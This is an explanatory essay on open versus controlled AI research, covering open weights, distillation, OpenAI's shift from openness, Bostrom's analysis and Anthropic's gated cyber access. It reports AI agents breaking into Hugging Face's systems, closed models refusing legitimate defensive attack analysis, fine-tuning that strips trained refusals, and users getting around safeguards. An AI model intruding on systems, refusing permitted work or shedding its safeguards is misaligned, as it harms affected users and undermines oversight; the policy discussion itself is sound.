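# Open or controlled research on advanced AI, AI self-awareness and human enhancement

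## What can be shared and who can withhold it

Open research is research whose results anyone may read, use and build on. In controlled research, the results stay with the people who produced or paid for them, or go only to people they approve. The choice between the two causes little trouble in most of science, but a good deal in three fields: advanced AI, AI self-awareness, and human enhancement, which means raising human abilities with drugs, devices or genetics. Results in these fields could give their holders powers that nobody else has, and a few could help someone do serious harm. Some people therefore want researchers to publish everything for free use, so that no company, army or rich group can keep it to itself. Others want researchers to withhold the most dangerous parts, or governments to control them.

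Part of the quarrel comes from the word "sharing", which covers acts as different as printing an article and handing over a working machine.

### What a developer can release

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces an answer. The numbers that make up the model are called its weights, and they start out random. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model data, measures how far each output was from the right one, and adjusts the weights slightly. This takes a lot of computation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training V4-Pro, a 2026 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took almost 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without training it.

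So a developer has several separate things to give away or keep.

| What the developer releases | What the recipient can then do | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A paper | Understand the method and try to repeat it | No |
| Code | Run the same training procedure, or run a model whose weights they already have | No, once anyone has a copy |
| Training data | Check what the model learned from, or train another model on it | Partly: links die, but copies survive |
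| Weights | Run the model on their own machines, retrain it, pass it on | No, once anyone has a copy |
| Use of a closed model | Send requests and keep the answers | Yes, at any time, except for answers already given |
| Gated access | Send requests that the public version would refuse | Yes, client by client |

A paper shares an idea, but its readers still need skilled staff, data and chips to use it. "Open" releases often leave out the parts most needed to repeat the work. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that outsiders cannot rebuild a model from scratch without the training code and data. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds that replication typically requires almost all of the components and a record of the development process.

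Weights are different because they are the finished product, and they are stored as a file. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, for example, has 304 billion parameters (roughly another word for weights) and takes up 167 gigabytes on Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish such models (Willison, 2026). That fits on a cheap portable drive, though running the model at a useful speed takes much more expensive hardware. The recipient can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on new examples, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning can teach a model to handle a hospital's paperwork, but the worry about misuse arises because it can also remove the refusals that the developer trained in.

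Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models "come with no undo button". The developer can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it, and cannot see what people do with the old one.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers use the model over the internet, through a website or an API (a channel that lets other programs send requests). The developer can monitor use, refuse requests, raise the price or stop offering the model. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5, from the US company Anthropic, had the highest score in the model rankings of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026). The company noted that the model was "currently unavailable", and customers who had built something on it had no copy of their own to run.

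Gated access further limits who can use a model. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on the same day, and that they are the same underlying model. Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations that pass its verification programmes and to some business customers through a security product. The two cost the same, so access to Mythos depends on Anthropic's approval rather than on paying a higher price.

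Even a closed model can be partly copied through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a large set of questions to the stronger model, stores the answers, and trains its own weaker model to produce similar ones. Without access to the stronger model's weights, the developer can still reproduce a good part of its skill, mostly in the areas the questions covered, for much less than the original cost. Although the stronger model's owner cannot take back answers it has already sold, it can forbid distillation in its terms of use, block accounts that look suspicious, or hide the step-by-step reasoning the model writes before it answers, which is especially useful to a copier.

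### Open weights and open source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Open-source AI also requires the code and enough information about the data to study the model and rebuild it. People often call any downloadable model "open source", which is usually wrong.

The usual reference for the stricter term is the Open Source AI Definition, published by the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make this possible, the developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

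The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists the results of a trial in which volunteers checked existing models against the draft definition. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. These are mostly research models little known outside the field. More famous models failed, including Meta's Llama 2, Grok from X, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral, because they lacked required components, had legal terms that conflicted with open-source principles, or both. The Initiative warns that these results are not certificates.

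Open-source advocates disagree about whether developers must share all their training data. The definition of open-source AI lets a developer describe data that it cannot legally pass on, such as medical records, instead of sharing it. Critics reply that without all the data nobody can fully reproduce the system or check its security. The Open Source Initiative answers that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, and that a good description would at least let a hospital assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. That seems a fair trade for medicine, but it means that outsiders may not be able to rebuild exactly even a model that qualifies as open source.

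Openness is a matter of degree, and Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* scores it out of 100. A model can earn up to 18 points, 6 for its availability and licence and 12 for what the developer discloses about how it was made, and the company rescales the total to 100. The top scorers, at 89, include Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, and Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative. Both lose points only on the licence for their training data. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, a closed model, earns 1 of the 18 points, for a score of 6.

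Licences can also restrict the use of open weights. Epoch AI lists Google's Gemma 4 as open for restricted use only, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as unrestricted. It is doubtful how much such restrictions achieve. Meta's licence terms forbade military use, but according to Özcan and colleagues, Chinese military users allegedly worked with Meta's models anyway. A developer can sue over a breach if it can find the user and a court will hear the case, but the licence doesn't technically prevent anyone from using the weights.

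### AI self-awareness

AI self-awareness is a system's ability to represent and report facts about itself, including its internal states. It comes in degrees, and researchers can test for it. They can ask a model whether it can browse the web, or how likely its last answer is to be right, and check the reply against the facts. In a more demanding test, they alter the numbers the model computes while producing an answer and see whether it reports a change.

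None of this implies that the system feels anything. Phenomenal consciousness means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the system. Reporting internal states and having experiences can each occur without the other. A phone reports its own battery level, but hardly anyone supposes that it feels tired. A newborn baby very probably feels pain but cannot report it. Chatbots make the two easy to confuse because they have learned from human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings. A model trained on such writing would produce fluent sentences about an inner life whether or not it had one.

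Research on AI self-awareness produces test questions, results and training techniques that are easy to share as papers and code. Tests that examine a model's internals require its weights, but customers of a closed model see only its outputs. CSET notes that outsiders' ability to audit closed models is often highly constrained. In practice, the company that owns the weights decides who may check what its model can report about itself.

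### Human enhancement

Human enhancement is the use of drugs, devices or genetic methods to raise human abilities beyond what treating illness requires. The same product can be a treatment or an enhancement. Modafinil treats narcolepsy, an illness that makes people fall asleep during the day, but a healthy student who takes it to stay alert through the night is using it as an enhancement. A brain-computer interface links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. Surgeons have implanted these devices in paralysed people, who can then move a cursor by thinking about it. A healthy person who wanted one to work faster would be seeking enhancement, though this use is still mostly hypothetical.

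The remaining example, selecting and editing embryos, concerns people who do not exist yet. Parents using in vitro fertilisation can have a clinic test several embryos and choose among them by a genetic score, a rough statistical prediction of some trait. Editing changes the embryo's DNA. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV.

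Sharing works differently here. Consider first what published weights did in one emergency. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports. For that it needed the file and computers to run it on. No published method in enhancement transfers an ability so directly:

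- Modafinil's formula is public knowledge. Somebody still has to manufacture pure tablets, and in many countries a doctor has to prescribe them. Of the three examples this is the closest to a file, since any competent chemical plant can copy a known molecule.
- A paper with the full design of a brain implant leaves its reader in need of a specialised factory, a neurosurgeon, and a clinic to look after the patient for years.
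- A genetic score is a list of numbers, much as weights are, and researchers publish many such scores for anyone to download. The numbers do nothing for a couple without a fertility clinic to create the embryos, take cells from them and read their DNA.

Access to enhancement is also easier to cut off than access to downloaded model weights, because a clinic can close and a manufacturer can stop production. But a change already made to a person is much harder to reverse, and an edited embryo can grow up and pass the edit on to children.

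### Who can withhold what

Companies have the most to withhold. They hold the weights of the leading closed models, the training data, unpublished methods, and the computers their customers depend on. In human enhancement, they hold patents, trial results and production lines. A company can also conceal that a result exists, so outsiders don't know to ask for it.

Armed forces can classify what they build. They can also download an open-weight model, train it further on secret material and release nothing. CSET thinks they may often prefer to work with the developer of a closed model, because open models may be too unreliable for sensitive uses and a partnership gives them more control over the training. The armed forces then withhold the adapted system and any knowledge of what it can do.

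Governments hold few frontier models (models at or near the highest capability of the day), but they can restrict others' work by classifying research, refusing to approve a drug or an implant, licensing clinics, and blocking exports of the chips that AI training needs. Export controls work less well once a model's weights are public. CSET explains that an open model is already trained and that fine-tuning it takes far less computing than the original training did, so a country short of chips can still use it.

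A wealthy buyer who rents a closed model does not stop anyone else from renting it. To exclude others, the buyer has to acquire something scarce: the company, an exclusive licence, a large block of computing capacity, or the working hours of one of the few surgeons who can place an implant. Prices can also exclude people without anyone intending it. In the June 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis, one task cost $3.25 on Claude Fable 5 and $0.04 on DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro. At those prices, a million such tasks would cost $3.25 million on Fable 5 and $40,000 on V4 Pro, a decisive difference for a small organisation.

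Control is concentrated if a few people from any of these groups decide who may use a powerful technology and for what. How much control a company gains by keeping its model's weights private depends heavily on how soon someone else publishes an equally good model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. It compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open-weight model available. It then looked back for the latest date on which the best model, open or closed, was not clearly better than that one, and averaged the time between the two dates.

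The length of the lag depends heavily on what counts as "not clearly better." Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch AI randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as level with an older leader if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of these reruns, which is a generous rule. If the open model must have the higher score outright, which is probably closer to what most people mean by catching up, the lag grows to six months.

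Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6, on 20 April 2026. That score falls between those of OpenAI's GPT-5, which reached 150.0 the previous August, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which reached 153.5 in November. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scores 158.2. Over the period, the best open model was 8 points behind on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart, and they were released more than eight months apart, which is another reason to treat four months as the low end.

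An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so by this measure the gap has widened slightly. A later reading with another index is similar. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so an American organisation that will not use Chinese models faces about twice the delay.

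All such figures average over many skills, and some of the skills that matter most for the argument show a longer lag. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, according to the summary in its *Open-weight models*. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months when it tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The model did about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on short, narrow hacking tasks, but only matched one from November 2025 on long exercises in simulated networks. AISI's earlier measurements had shown a lag of six to ten months, so by its reckoning open models are catching up in this area. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but still "significantly less capable" than the best closed American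 models.

Epoch AI itself says four months may understate the real gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders cannot see, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt its main index so that developers cannot train on most of the test.

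The other reason, which is harder to fix, is that Epoch AI can only score a model that has enough public results, and the leading closed companies do not always release their most capable models. Its table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, for instance, as "Unreleased" and gives it no score. Raschka adds the same caution about private models to his own count of days. Both measure the gap between models the public can download and models the public can pay to use. The gap between downloadable models and those a company runs only for itself could be larger, and only the company can measure it.

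## The case for open development

Supporters of open AI development make four arguments, often without separating them. The first is that nobody can monopolise a decisive technology if everyone can have it. The second is that outsiders can inspect and repair a model they can download. The third is that free models push down the price of paid ones. The fourth is that people who run a model on their own machines keep control of their data and tools. The monopoly argument is the oldest and concerns the highest stakes.

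### Denying anyone a monopoly

Bill Hibbard (2008), in *Open Source AI*, wrote that people usually pictured the danger as AI against humanity but should also worry about AI helping a small group become dictators over everyone else. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, compared the people who design and fund advanced AI to politicians and company directors, because their decisions affect others, who have to trust them not to serve themselves. Transparency is the standard protection against that kind of corruption, so he wanted AI designs to be public and the law to treat the designers as agents of all humanity. He also worried that if people can buy artificial extensions to their brains, their intelligence will depend on what they can afford, and the less intelligent will no longer be able to follow politics.

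Governments keep the designs of nuclear weapons secret, which probably makes everyone safer, and this is an obvious objection to open AI development. Hibbard accepted that the secrecy has arguably helped, but he thought weapons were a bad analogy for AI. An elite that uses a nuclear weapon destroys productive capacity and loses its legitimacy, so it has reasons to hold back. If it uses AI selfishly, it gains power without losing production, and it can use the AI to stop anyone else from building one. This is the best argument in the paper, but it assumes that advanced AI is decisive enough for a sole owner to prevent others from getting it.

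Hibbard conceded that a public design might help malicious or incompetent people build harmful AI. He expected well-meaning developers to stay ahead of them, because progress would be gradual and democratic governments controlled far more technological resources than any other institution. The second reason is weaker now, since companies hold most frontier models.

In December 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* asked whether publishing everything would mostly help "Dr. Evil" and "Dr. Amoral" catch up with "Dr. Good". *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) replied that nobody can tell whether Dr. Good is good if he works in secret. Hibbard expected the first human-level systems to need more computing than most institutions could afford, and their owners to use them to earn money and buy more, so he did not think openness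 would produce many equally strong AIs. He wanted openness so that the public could watch those few owners. His example was Volkswagen, which used trade secrecy to hide that its emissions software did not do what the company claimed.

Ben Goertzel, who has researched artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can handle roughly any intellectual task) for decades, wants to spread its power widely. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) say they distrust self-appointed elites "even if they are genuine saints". They argue that restricting AGI to such a group doesn't make it safe, because someone may subvert the leaders, outsiders may seize the project by force, or a member may defect with the results. They admit that terrorists could copy an open project and that nobody can weigh these dangers rigorously. They are somewhat reassured that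 terrorist groups make little use of dangerous knowledge that is already public, apparently because their members rarely have the engineering skills. That reassurance weakens as AI models become able to supply those skills.

Goertzel now runs SingularityNET, a company that builds decentralised AI. The Lifeboat Foundation's *The Path to Robust deAGI* summarises his plan, in which communities own the chip clusters and participants coordinate through digital tokens, so that no single corporation or state can capture AGI. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Goertzel (2026) rejects the idea of getting AGI into the right hands. He writes that grandiosity and self-protection can take hold of any person, company or nation under pressure, including himself.

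Goertzel's plan has a hardware problem. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that AI has improved by using ever more computing, data and electricity, so it is moving into larger data centres, whereas computers after the 1970s became smaller and more widely distributed. Goertzel's community-owned clusters are meant to counter this centralisation, but they would have to compete with the richest companies in the world. Hibbard's version is less affected, because the public can watch a few giant systems without owning one.

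Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, makes an argument for openness that doesn't require AI to be decisive. In interviews in 2023 and 2024 he said that people would soon get most of their information through AI assistants. If a few companies on the American west coast owned all the assistants, they would shape what the whole world reads. He wanted open base models that any country or group could adapt to its own language and values, for much the same reason that a democracy needs more than one newspaper. His argument depends on people relying on assistants heavily enough for the owners' choices to matter. He also thought existing systems were too far from human intelligence to be very dangerous, so openness seemed to him to carry little risk.

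### OpenAI's promise and its retreat

OpenAI's founders also began with the fear that someone else would develop advanced AI first. In May 2015 Sam Altman, later its chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He suggested a project whose technology "belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit", according to a court exhibit in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Musk particularly feared the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind and what he called in 2016 its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", as quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

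In its founding statement of 11 December, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit that would build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. It said AI should be "an extension of individual human wills", a phrase close to Musk's later case for brain implants. It would share any patents with the world and "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, but it did not require them to publish everything.

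The statement originally also made a weaker promise than the version now on OpenAI's website, which no longer includes a qualification about safety. The current page says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which reproduced the statement the day it was made, has "as is possible safely", and so does the quotation the next day in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015).

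Three weeks after the announcement, Ilya Sutskever, the research director, told Musk and Altman in an email that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. He had been convinced by the same Alexander essay that Hibbard would answer in public. He argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, and capabilities then rise very quickly, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 to show that Musk had known its mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The email is awkward for OpenAI too, because Sutskever added that sharing was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About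 OpenAI* highlighted that passage.

By OpenAI's account, the founders realised in early 2017 that AGI would need billions of dollars' worth of computing. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk gave the non-profit under $45 million and other donors gave it over $90 million. During negotiations over a for-profit structure, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, warned Musk in an email that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*). They still feared a dictatorship, but they were now trying to prevent one by arguing over who would control the company, and publication was no longer part of the argument.

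OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019. That year it held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months, citing the risk of misuse, then published the weights. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an API. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it left out the model's size, hardware and training data, citing both competition and safety. By then its stated mission was to spread AGI's benefits, and it could argue that a free chatbot does that while the weights stay private.

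OpenAI has since released some models openly. In 2022 it published Whisper, which transcribes speech. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models and its first open language models since GPT-2. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model that is closed.

Musk sued OpenAI, alleging that it had broken a "founding agreement" that included a commitment to open-source its language models. OpenAI answered that no formal agreement existed, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Musk's lawyer said the breach came with a $10 billion Microsoft deal in 2023, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland rejected the claims because Musk had sued too late. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on the merits. The Los Angeles Times'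 *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk said he would appeal.

The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI was ever obliged to make its models open. The documents suggest that its founders never firmly intended to publish AGI, though a reader of the 2015 announcement could easily have thought they did. While OpenAI was still publishing its code, Goertzel warned on his website that the company had made no long-term commitment to openness.

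### Inspection, prices and control

The other three arguments are more practical, and they would matter even if nobody could take over the world with AI.

The case for inspection comes from open-source software, where Linus's law holds that if enough people look, every bug will be easy for someone. For AI specifically, Hibbard thought nobody could prove that a system would stay friendly as it developed, so the next best thing was to have as many intelligent people as possible search its design for flaws. In 2008 that meant reading something a person had written, but a modern model's weights come from training, so outsiders mostly have to test how the model behaves or study its internals with special tools. They do find flaws this way, but repairing one downloaded copy doesn't repair the others, whereas most Linux users install updates that include fixes. The argument therefore assumes that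 enough competent people look and that the people running the model adopt the resulting fixes.

*Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) cites a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, where Krikorian is chief technology officer. According to the report, open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4% of the revenue. If these figures are right, an open model earns roughly a twelfth as much as a closed one for the same amount of work. Users don't necessarily save that much, because many run open models on their own machines and pay for chips and electricity instead. Still, the revenue gap is consistent with the large difference in price per task that Artificial Analysis found.

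The price argument also assumes that someone will keep paying to train these models, but it is unclear who will. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) concedes that investors have put far less into open-weight companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic, and cites Linux and Android as precedents for profitable businesses built on open-source software. Both precedents are encouraging, but training a frontier model requires far more computing power than the laptop a volunteer can use to improve Linux.

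An open model gives users more control over what it does and where it runs. After the July 2026 break-in, Brookings recounts, Hugging Face first tried two of Anthropic's closed models, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards didn't distinguish between analysing an attack and launching one. Hugging Face then used an open model. A downloaded model can also run inside a car or a rescue drone, where waiting even a few tens of milliseconds for a distant data centre may be too long.

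This argument assumes that users can afford the hardware and that the weights are what tie them to a supplier. Krikorian, who supports open development, doubts the second assumption. He thinks power is moving to the "harness", the software around a model that determines what it can access, remember and do. He compares its users to farmers who bought their tractors outright while the manufacturer kept control of the software. Someone whose assistant has stored years of notes in a proprietary format may be unable to switch suppliers, even if the underlying model is free.

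### The letter of July 2026

All three practical arguments appear in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. It began with 35 companies, by Krikorian's count, and had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories include Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta, SpaceX, Palantir, Mozilla and Hugging Face, and OpenAI signed later. The French developer Mistral signed, but the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai did not. Anthropic did not sign either. Three days after the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply that stressed the risks.

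The signatories ask American policymakers to do four things:

- give startups and researchers more access to computing;
- pay for shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods;
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models;
- treat distillation as a normal technique, and deal with unlawful copying of closed models through narrower rules.

The letter's signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", chiefly that developers cannot control them after release or easily trace modified versions. They answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models also fail or are broken into, sometimes in ways outsiders cannot detect. The signatories do not promise in the letter to publish anything or ask for public training data or code, so a company could follow all their advice without showing anyone the full design that Hibbard wanted to see.

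Most of the letter's signatories would profit from what it recommends. Nvidia and AMD sell chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computers, which people need whether or not the model is free. Together AI and Fireworks AI charge customers for running open models. DoorDash, Uber and Spotify can expect to pay less for AI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg followed in August with a 6,500-word manifesto for open AI, and Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) agreed with the idea but called him the last person to trust with it. Not signing also suits Anthropic's business, since it sells closed models. The letter may still be right, but given these interests, the number of signatories is weak evidence that it is.

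The signatories object as customers when they warn about technology "in the hands of a few providers". With too few suppliers, prices rise, one failure affects everybody, and nobody can switch. Several good-enough models would solve that, even if they trailed the best by four months and a dozen companies owned all the data centres. The warning resembles Hibbard's, but he and Goertzel were worried about people who have no defence against whoever holds the strongest system. For them, four months could be too long if the leader used the time to shut everyone else out.

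The remedies differ too. A government that built the only advanced AI and published its entire design would come close to what Hibbard hoped for in 2008, but customers would have only one supplier. The letter's signatories want a competitive market led by the United States, which they could get even if the strongest models stayed private, as OpenAI's do.

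## The case for restricting the most capable systems

Most people who want restrictions on AI research think researchers should publish nearly everything and hold back only the small part that could do great harm. The hard questions are what belongs in that part and who may use it.

### Bostrom's analysis by kind of openness

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers openness separately for source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Bostrom thought almost any increase in openness was desirable in the near term, because free code and ideas spread useful technology at very little cost. The exceptions were a few narrow applications, such as the code for autonomous weapons. He was less sure about the medium term. A laboratory that chose to be more open would probably speed up progress, but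 a rule requiring everyone to be open might slow it down, since companies would expect to earn less from their discoveries.

He considered two long-term problems. The control problem is how to make a very advanced AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who control such an AI to use it for the common good.

He worried most about sharing source code and science, which he treated together. If all developers have the same algorithms, the leader may be unable to pause for safety work without losing its lead. Sharing would also make it harder for a small group to monopolise AI, an effect that both he and Hibbard found attractive. But it would reduce the chance of a single authority able to settle global disputes, and he thought the lack of one might be catastrophic if some future technology made attack much easier than defence. He judged that the overall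 effect on the political problem was negative for someone who mainly wants to avoid human extinction. He found openness easier to defend for someone who cares mostly about people alive today, because they would gain from faster progress and widely shared benefits.

Code published long before advanced AI arrives will have spread anyway by the time it matters, so a developer could publish openly at first and stop later. Sutskever gave Musk and Altman similar advice. But Bostrom pointed out that if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, nobody can rely on its openness as a promise to share the benefits.

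In a footnote, he wrote that sharing data is much like sharing code, except that it may expose private information and that many datasets are useful for only one application. Sharing safety techniques seemed to him "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He suspected that safety work gains more from outsiders than other AI work does, because developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance, which they can measure.

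He thought openness about capabilities had mixed long-term effects. Governments and the public can prepare better if they know what AI can do and what its developers expect next, but developers may take more risks if they can see how close their rivals are. He generally welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance. It helps projects whose aims many people share, and a competitor who expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners.

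Bostrom's list omits model weights, and its nearest item is source code. Published weights reveal more than source code, so his worry about late-stage openness applies to them at least as much. He offered arguments but no measurements, and called his conclusions tentative.

### GPT-2 and structured access

In 2019 OpenAI tried a middle course between open and restricted release by publishing GPT-2 in stages. The model could write fairly convincing paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. In February it published a version less than a tenth the size of the full model, followed by larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Meanwhile it watched for misuse and let a few universities study the versions it had not yet published. In November it said it had seen no strong evidence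 of misuse.

By then two recent Brown University graduates had trained and published their own copy, so OpenAI's head start lasted about six months. It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented anything. The model looks harmless next to today's, but OpenAI could not have known that in February 2019.

Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profits, calls this staged release and lists alternatives. Researchers can delay publication until a defence is ready, announce a release date in advance, or wait until another group is close to the same result. These measures don't prevent misuse permanently, but they make it harder and give others time to prepare.

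In computer security, someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker before telling the public, so that the maker can fix it. Partnership on AI points out that researchers who learn to make realistic fake videos have no such maker to tell, because the weakness is in human eyesight.

All these schedules normally end in publication. In a 2022 paper, Toby Shevlane, a researcher at Oxford, described an alternative called structured access. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and limits who can use it, what they can do with it, and whether they can modify or copy it. The developer can give researchers deeper access than it gives ordinary customers, and can change the rules as it learns more. OpenAI's API for GPT-3 was an early example. Gated access, in which the developer vets users, is the strict form of structured access.

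Partnership on AI warned that anyone can claim to be a researcher, that checking such claims takes resources, and that the people who do the vetting may face accusations of gatekeeping. It also warned that a company might protect its intellectual property and call this social responsibility.

### Project Glasswing

The largest test of gated access so far began on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the OpenBSD operating system was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

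Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use. The aim was to let defenders repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool. This resembles the security custom of telling a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public. The custom suits Mythos better than it would have suited GPT-2, because a maker or maintainer can fix most software flaws.

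Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that the project was adding about 150 members in more than 15 countries. The company chose organisations for which a software attack would be catastrophic for others. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included power, water and healthcare companies. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also joined, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

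Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools, roughly a thousand times as many as it had given access. On these estimates, restricting access would give a small group a head start of perhaps a year, during which most defenders would not have the tools.

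In the June announcement, Anthropic said that no developer it knew of had built safeguards strong enough for a public release. A week later it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards that send risky requests to a weaker model. Either the safeguards had improved very quickly or the company had accepted a lower standard. According to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026), the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to bar foreign nationals from both Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, reportedly after Amazon and others warned that users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic could not practically check nationality on a shared service, so it switched both models off for everyone.

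About two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, by Semafor's count, but not to the foreign organisations the company had given access.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider programme with three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the admission rules.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Who decides |
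|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Anthropic, with a target of two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and writing the tools for them | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Anthropic, with a target of two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on power grids, flight systems, bank transfers and the like | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Anthropic together with the US government, with no target |

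Individuals must show a passport or similar document. A company's in-house red team (people who attack its systems to test them) needs proof of a real security programme and authorisation for each test. Existing Glasswing members went straight into the top tier.

The access tiers make a large difference to what users can do with a model. Anthropic tested the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, on ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each, and varied only the user's level of approval and the safeguards that came with it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the ordinary safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the safeguards blocked 46 attempts and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34.

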